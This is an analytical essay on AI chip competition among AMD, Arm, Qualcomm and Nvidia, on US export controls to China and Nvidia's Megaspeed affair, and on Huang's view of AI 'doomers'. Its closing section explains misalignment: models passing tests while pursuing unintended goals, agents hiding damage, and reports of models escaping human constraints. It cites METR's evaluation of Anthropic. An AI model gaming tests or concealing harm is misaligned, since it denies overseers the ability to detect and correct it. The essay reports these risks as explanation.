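When Su spoke to Thompson, AMD was selling its MI300 GPUs for AI to companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's. Thompson suggested that tightly integrated products like Nvidia's tend to win while a technology is young. Looking five years ahead, Su expected AI methods to settle down and customers to save money and power with systems tailored to their own work. She thought no single company could supply all of those systems.

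AMD had prepared for this by building processors from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that it joins in one package. It could combine CPU and GPU chiplets in the MI300A for scientific computing, or use only GPU chiplets in the MI300X for AI. AMD, Intel and others also supported open standards for the links between processors, so that customers could mix equipment from different companies.

Su also thought that programmers would come to depend less on CUDA. Writing code for one particular chip takes a long time, so developers prefer more general tools such as PyTorch or OpenAI's Triton. Thompson asked whether this would help AMD only at large companies that had done the work themselves. Su said it would spread across the industry. She compared this to AMD's return to the server market, where cloud companies thought its first Zen CPUs were "pretty good" and bought more as each generation improved.

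AMD's AI accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, compared with about $115 billion for Nvidia's data center business in its fiscal year to January 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if the two companies meet certain targets.

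The deal shows that a leading AI company is willing to run important work without CUDA, but it is weaker evidence about other companies. OpenAI develops Triton and has engineers who can adapt its models to new chips, so it probably depends on CUDA less than a hospital or a car company does. AMD also had to offer a large incentive.

### Arm starts selling chips

Haas was already moving Arm closer to finished chips in January 2024. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas*, he described compute subsystems, in which Arm combines its CPU cores with the connections between them and tests the whole design. A chip with 12 to 16 cores once seemed large, but Microsoft's Cobalt had 128, and getting that many cores to work together is difficult. One customer told Arm that a subsystem had saved it 80 person-years. Arm could charge more for these designs than for separate parts.

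Thompson thought this would bring Arm into conflict with Qualcomm. Haas said he did not see Qualcomm as a competitor, because it was above Arm in the supply chain and built on Arm's technology. By March 2026 Arm was selling its own data center CPU, so that answer no longer applied.

Meta had planned to license a subsystem, which contains about 95 percent of the design, and finish the chip itself, but in 2025 it asked Arm to do the rest. Haas agreed after Meta said it did not mind Arm selling the chip to others. He argued that the market had room because agents were driving up demand for CPUs, which run the agents' tools and manage the tokens that GPUs produce. If a data center needs four to six times as many CPUs and its owner does not want to take electricity from the GPUs, the CPUs have to be efficient.

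Nvidia was making a similar bet with its Vera CPU. Haas said the two had different purposes:

| | Arm's CPU | Nvidia's Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | General work, including agents | Keeping Nvidia's Rubin GPUs supplied with data |
| First racks | Small and air-cooled | 256 CPUs, liquid-cooled |
| Memory | Standard, for lower cost and more capacity | Low-power |

Air cooling lets a customer put Arm's CPUs in parts of a data center that have no liquid cooling. Haas offered to make a liquid-cooled version if customers wanted one, so the two products may become more similar.

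Haas claimed that Arm delivers twice the performance per watt of x86. As support, he cited Amazon's figure of 40 to 50 percent for Graviton, its Arm-based CPU. If that figure is a gain in performance per watt, it falls well short of double. If it is a cut in power for the same work, performance per watt is about 1.7 to 2 times as high. Haas conceded that x86 remains very good at running old software on companies' own machines.

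TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometer node, where capacity is scarce, and Haas acknowledged that Arm depends on a partner to secure production there. He was more worried about memory, which Arm's buyers have to find themselves. He said he would have given investors a higher sales forecast if more memory had been available. Arm also had to learn to manage inventory, returns and chips that fail in use, which a company that only licenses designs doesn't have to handle.

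### AI on phones and PCs

Amon expected a lot of AI to move out of the data center. In May 2023 he said that running every query in the cloud would be too expensive, and that companies did not want private data to leave their devices. Qualcomm had already run an image generator on a phone and planned to show language models with more than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Gelsinger made the same case later that year, adding that a nearby chip can answer faster. The privacy argument still holds, but agents have made the largest models more useful, and those do not fit on a phone. Haas, whose company earns royalties on phone chips, said in March 2026 that devices would run some AI but not everything would happen "in your pocket".

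### One system or parts from many suppliers

Su and Amon both argued that many companies working on separate parts would achieve more than a single company designing everything. Huang's position is less rigid than they made it sound, since he told Stratechery in March 2026 that Nvidia designs its systems as a whole but lets customers take whichever pieces they like.

Events since the interviews partly support both sides. Nvidia's sales show that most buyers still want its systems, and AMD has moved in the same direction by buying ZT Systems, a server maker, and designing complete racks. But OpenAI has turned to AMD, Meta to Arm, and Microsoft to Intel's packaging, while Nvidia itself has added Groq's technology and made its deal for Intel's CPUs. The biggest customers are combining chips from several suppliers, but mostly around Nvidia's GPUs. Su expected large GPUs to stay at the center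 "for a while", and the five years she gave for the change run until 2029.

### How much AI work falls to CPUs

In 2023 and 2024, Gelsinger, Haas and Su all expected CPUs to take over a good share of inference, especially for smaller models. Haas compared this shift to earlier kinds of arithmetic that started on separate chips and later moved into the CPU. CPUs did become important again, but mainly because agents' tools run on them.

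Huang and Haas disagree about which CPUs suit this work. Huang wants the fastest possible individual cores, so that GPUs don't sit idle waiting for the CPU. He dismissed CPUs with hundreds of slower cores as products for cloud companies that rent them out by the core. Haas wants many efficient cores, perhaps with an agent running on each.

An invented example shows how close the two positions are. Suppose a GPU serves 400 agents at once, and each agent alternates between 10 seconds on the GPU and 10 seconds using a tool on one CPU core. To keep the GPU full, another 400 agents must be using tools, which takes 400 cores. If the cores are twice as fast, the tools need only 5 seconds, and 200 cores are enough to keep the GPU just as busy. Each agent then finishes a round in 15 seconds rather than 20. But if a fast core uses more than twice as much power as a slow one, the slow cores leave more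 electricity for GPUs. Huang's choice of faster cores therefore suits customers who pay for speed, and Haas's choice of slower ones suits data centers that are short of power.

Demand in 2026 supports their shared claim that AI needs more CPUs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all struggle to get enough CPU production from TSMC, according to analyst Ben Bajarin in 快科技's *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑！陈立武：18A芯片工艺签下首家外部客户* (2026), and Microsoft's new agreement with Intel also covers future server CPUs. This demand doesn't show which kind of CPU is better, because customers in a shortage buy what they can get. It also gives Intel another chance to win the orders from outside customers Gelsinger was counting on.

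## Export controls on China and fears of advanced AI

Nvidia's sales in China depend on what the American and Chinese governments allow. In 2022 Huang expected the American limits to cost Nvidia little. By 2025 he thought they were helping China build a rival to Nvidia. By 2026 the Chinese government was the main barrier to its chips.

### Four years of restricted chips

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the A100 and H100, its best AI chips. The limit covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. A month later Huang told Stratechery that the limit left "plenty of envelope" for Nvidia's business. He said most Chinese customers could use other Nvidia chips, many of which fit the same sockets, and the rest could apply for a license.

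Thompson was more worried, saying the rules gave a whole market a strong incentive to move away from CUDA. Huang, in his answer, discussed only what customers could still buy. Less than three years later, Thompson's worry had become Huang's main argument against the controls.

Nvidia responded to the limits with slower versions of the same chips, the A800 and H800. In March 2023 Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia physically "fused" the slower versions, which permanently slows their arithmetic, their links or both. They ran the same software as the originals.

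Slow links do the most harm in large systems, because chips that share a job have to keep exchanging results. Suppose a job takes one chip 1,000 seconds, and each exchange takes 1 second over fast links and 2 seconds over slow ones. If ten chips split the work and exchange results once, they finish in 101 or 102 seconds, so the slow links add about 1 percent. A thousand chips finish in 2 or 3 seconds, so the slow links add 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but Huang described the same pattern, in which adding chips stops helping sooner when the links are slower.

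Good engineers can get around some of these limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and had arranged the work so the chips kept calculating while data traveled between them. By then the US had banned sales of the H800 to China too.

| Chips | What they are | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Nvidia's best AI chips in 2022 | Need a US license since August 2022 |
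| A800, H800 | The same chips, slowed down | Allowed until the US tightened its rules in October 2023 |
| H20 | A Hopper chip with much less computing power | Stopped by the US in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | A Hopper chip with more memory than the H100 | Approved by the US in December 2025; few deliveries before August 2026; stopped by November 2026 |

When Huang spoke to Stratechery in May 2025, the US had just stopped sales of the H20. He said Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion and given up $15 billion of sales, in a market worth about $50 billion a year. Nine days later Nvidia reported a smaller charge, $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. Huang also put the lost taxes at about $3 billion. At the federal rate of 21 percent, Nvidia would owe that much only if more than $14 billion of the $15 billion were profit, so he was either counting other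 taxes or guessing.

By March 2026 the US had approved the more powerful H200, but China was not letting it in. Huang told Stratechery he was not surprised, because China naturally wanted to develop its own technology. He said that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, had just had a record year, and that five or six other Chinese AI chip companies had gone public.

The US licensed more Chinese buyers over the following months, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August China began to admit H200s case by case, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first went to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company apparently had American permission to buy up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese chips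 already led the mainland market.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang estimated the market at $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, so even in its best recent quarter Nvidia got less than a fifth of it.

### Huang's argument for selling to China

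Huang first made his full case to Thompson in May 2025, when he attacked the AI diffusion rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule in January 2025 to set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with different limits for different groups of countries. Huang called it "exactly wrong" for a country that wants to lead in AI. The Trump administration had just said it would not enforce the rule, but he thought that solved only 10 percent of the problem and that China was the other 90 percent.

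His argument, which he repeated in March 2026, has four steps:

1. Developers write for the platform with the most users, and their programs attract more users.
2. Half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese.
3. If those researchers cannot buy American chips, they will build up a Chinese platform.
4. China gives away many of its AI models, and models made for Chinese chips will carry that platform to other countries.

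Thompson told Huang that he agreed. He thought the US had it backwards in limiting chips while letting China buy the machines that make them, since the machines are easier to track. He therefore raised few objections to Huang's views on this subject.

Nvidia's history supports the claim that developers follow users. Huang told Thompson that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that half of the developers are in the Chinese market. The figure for researchers is less helpful because many Chinese researchers live abroad, as Huang himself noted when he mentioned how many work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The think tank MacroPolo studied the top fifth of researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 47 percent had earned their first degree in China, but only 28 percent worked there.

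It is also unclear how much the controls have contributed to China's efforts to build its own platform. In 2015, years before the US restricted AI chips, China set targets for making more of its own chips. Huang could reply that the controls sped this up by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which seems likely. But if China now limits imports to protect its chipmakers, as he says, Nvidia will not win those customers back just because the US lets it sell to them.

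His fear about Chinese models spreading has partly come true. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairmen called this a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work.

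But a company that downloads a Chinese model can run it on Nvidia's chips, and in the United States it almost certainly does. The models have spread without Huawei's chips. Huang's prediction could come true only if the models ran much better on Chinese chips than on Nvidia's, and Nvidia has a strong incentive to make popular models run well on its own chips.

### Dario Amodei's case for controls

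In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the best-known reply to arguments like Huang's, the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just released a model that rivaled American ones, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei thought DeepSeek's success made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

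Amodei accepted that DeepSeek's engineers were very good. But the cost of reaching a given level of AI was falling quickly everywhere, and he estimated that DeepSeek had matched American models that were seven to ten months old. Companies use such savings to train better models, so they keep buying more chips. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He called well-enforced controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips".

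Amodei was also worried about military power, which Huang left out of his argument to Thompson. If only the US and its allies had such AI, they might gain a lasting lead, because AI can help build better AI. If China also had it, China could direct more of its talent and money toward military uses.

The essay disputes how soon a Chinese platform could replace American chips but barely addresses what would happen after that. The evidence from 2025 favors Amodei on timing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's for inference.

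Huang has a better case over ten years. He and Amodei could both be right, because controls could hold China back while its chips are scarce and leave Nvidia with a stronger competitor afterward. Choosing between them then depends on how much the next few years matter, and they will matter more to someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful soon. Both men also have money at stake, since Huang wants to sell chips in China and Amodei's company competes with Chinese models.

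### The rules now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that Kessler runs, issued new rules that took effect on 19 November 2026. They are meant to stop Chinese companies that cannot import a chip from renting one in another country. BIS (2026) said it wanted to do this while "promoting the global adoption of American technology", a goal that Huang shares.

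Sellers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

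The rules also require licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is an American company that meets certain conditions. Older license requirements apply again to other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia had just announced large projects there when Huang spoke to Thompson in May 2025.

BIS withdrew most of the AI diffusion rule at the same time, including its controls on AI model weights. Huang had attacked the rule, but Nvidia now faces tighter limits on Chinese customers abroad than it did then.

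BIS's handling of the H200 is also disputed. Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales to China faster, according to three unnamed people in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

In November 2026 Nvidia's compliance with export controls became a public issue because of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought its chips. Megaspeed allegedly helped China obtain chips, or the use of them, in violation of American rules. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*, puts the sales involved at more than $7.5 billion, based on press reports.

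The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) have confirmed much less. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which is still open. The two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

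The same month as that request for records, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He may not have known about the request yet. But the two departments also say that, under the Trump administration, the government has charged seventeen people in six investigations over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Even if only some of those charges hold up, his statement was too strong.

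Huang resigned on 12 November, after press reports about his ties to Megaspeed's chief executive, whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Five days later Nvidia's board chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him by a unanimous vote on 23 November. Nvidia said the board was satisfied with Huang's candor and, after input from senior US officials, was confident he posed no national security risk.

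President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump also said the attorney general had confirmed that officials had no evidence Huang had broken the law. No investigation has published a finding that clears Huang or Nvidia. Trump still wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls.

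A committee of independent directors is investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort against Huang. Nvidia has also set up a National Security and Export Control Committee, also made up of independent directors, and is looking for its first chief compliance officer. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang and the board still owed Congress answers, and California's attorney general is investigating the company, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026).

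This matters for whether export controls can work, since Amodei's case depends on the US enforcing them well. It doesn't settle whether selling to China is good policy.

### "Doomers" in Washington

In their May 2025 interview, the only danger of AI itself that Huang and Thompson discussed was job loss. Huang expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create many others, because employers were short of workers. He said American unemployment was at "all-time lows", which was wrong. The rate was 4.2 percent, up from 3.4 percent two years earlier.

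Ten months later, asked what he had learned about Washington, Huang said he was surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated" there. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. He said these people used science fiction to frighten policymakers who do not understand the technology. He suspected that scary stories help some of them raise money, and that others want regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor their own companies. He accepted that some people are genuinely concerned, and said warning people was different from scaring them.

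Huang named no one, so nobody can check these motives, and a person's motives for giving a warning would not make it false. Some AI companies do combine warnings with fundraising. But Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and he had no company to promote. Huang has a motive of his own, since he believes these fears shaped the policies that have cost Nvidia billions of dollars.

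The best argument for concern is that companies train an AI model until it behaves well in tests, but cannot yet read its goals from the numbers inside it. A model might learn to pass the tests while pursuing something its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. A person can usually ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that works for days with access to a company's computers can do more damage before anyone notices. A more capable agent may also be better at hiding the damage.

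METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this risk in October 2026 when it reviewed a report by Anthropic. Anthropic had said that as of July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

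METR's conclusion gives Huang some support against people who say today's models are about to cause a disaster. It is much less reassuring about the future he predicts, in which agents become up to 100,000 times faster within five years and take over a large share of the world's work. If AI improves anything like that much, the main reason for thinking it safe will disappear, and companies will need better safeguards and tests than METR found.

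Chinese officials read similar warnings. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay saying that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay may serve political purposes, but it was not meant to raise money for an American start-up.

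Huang's greater fear was that the US would adopt AI too slowly. He said Europe had invented much of the technology of the last industrial revolution and then fallen behind because the US made better use of it. He cited AI's falling popularity in American polls as evidence that the same could happen to the US. But people can dislike a technology and still use it, and they may worry more about their jobs or electricity bills than about extinction. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, so fear of AI has not slowed spending on it much.
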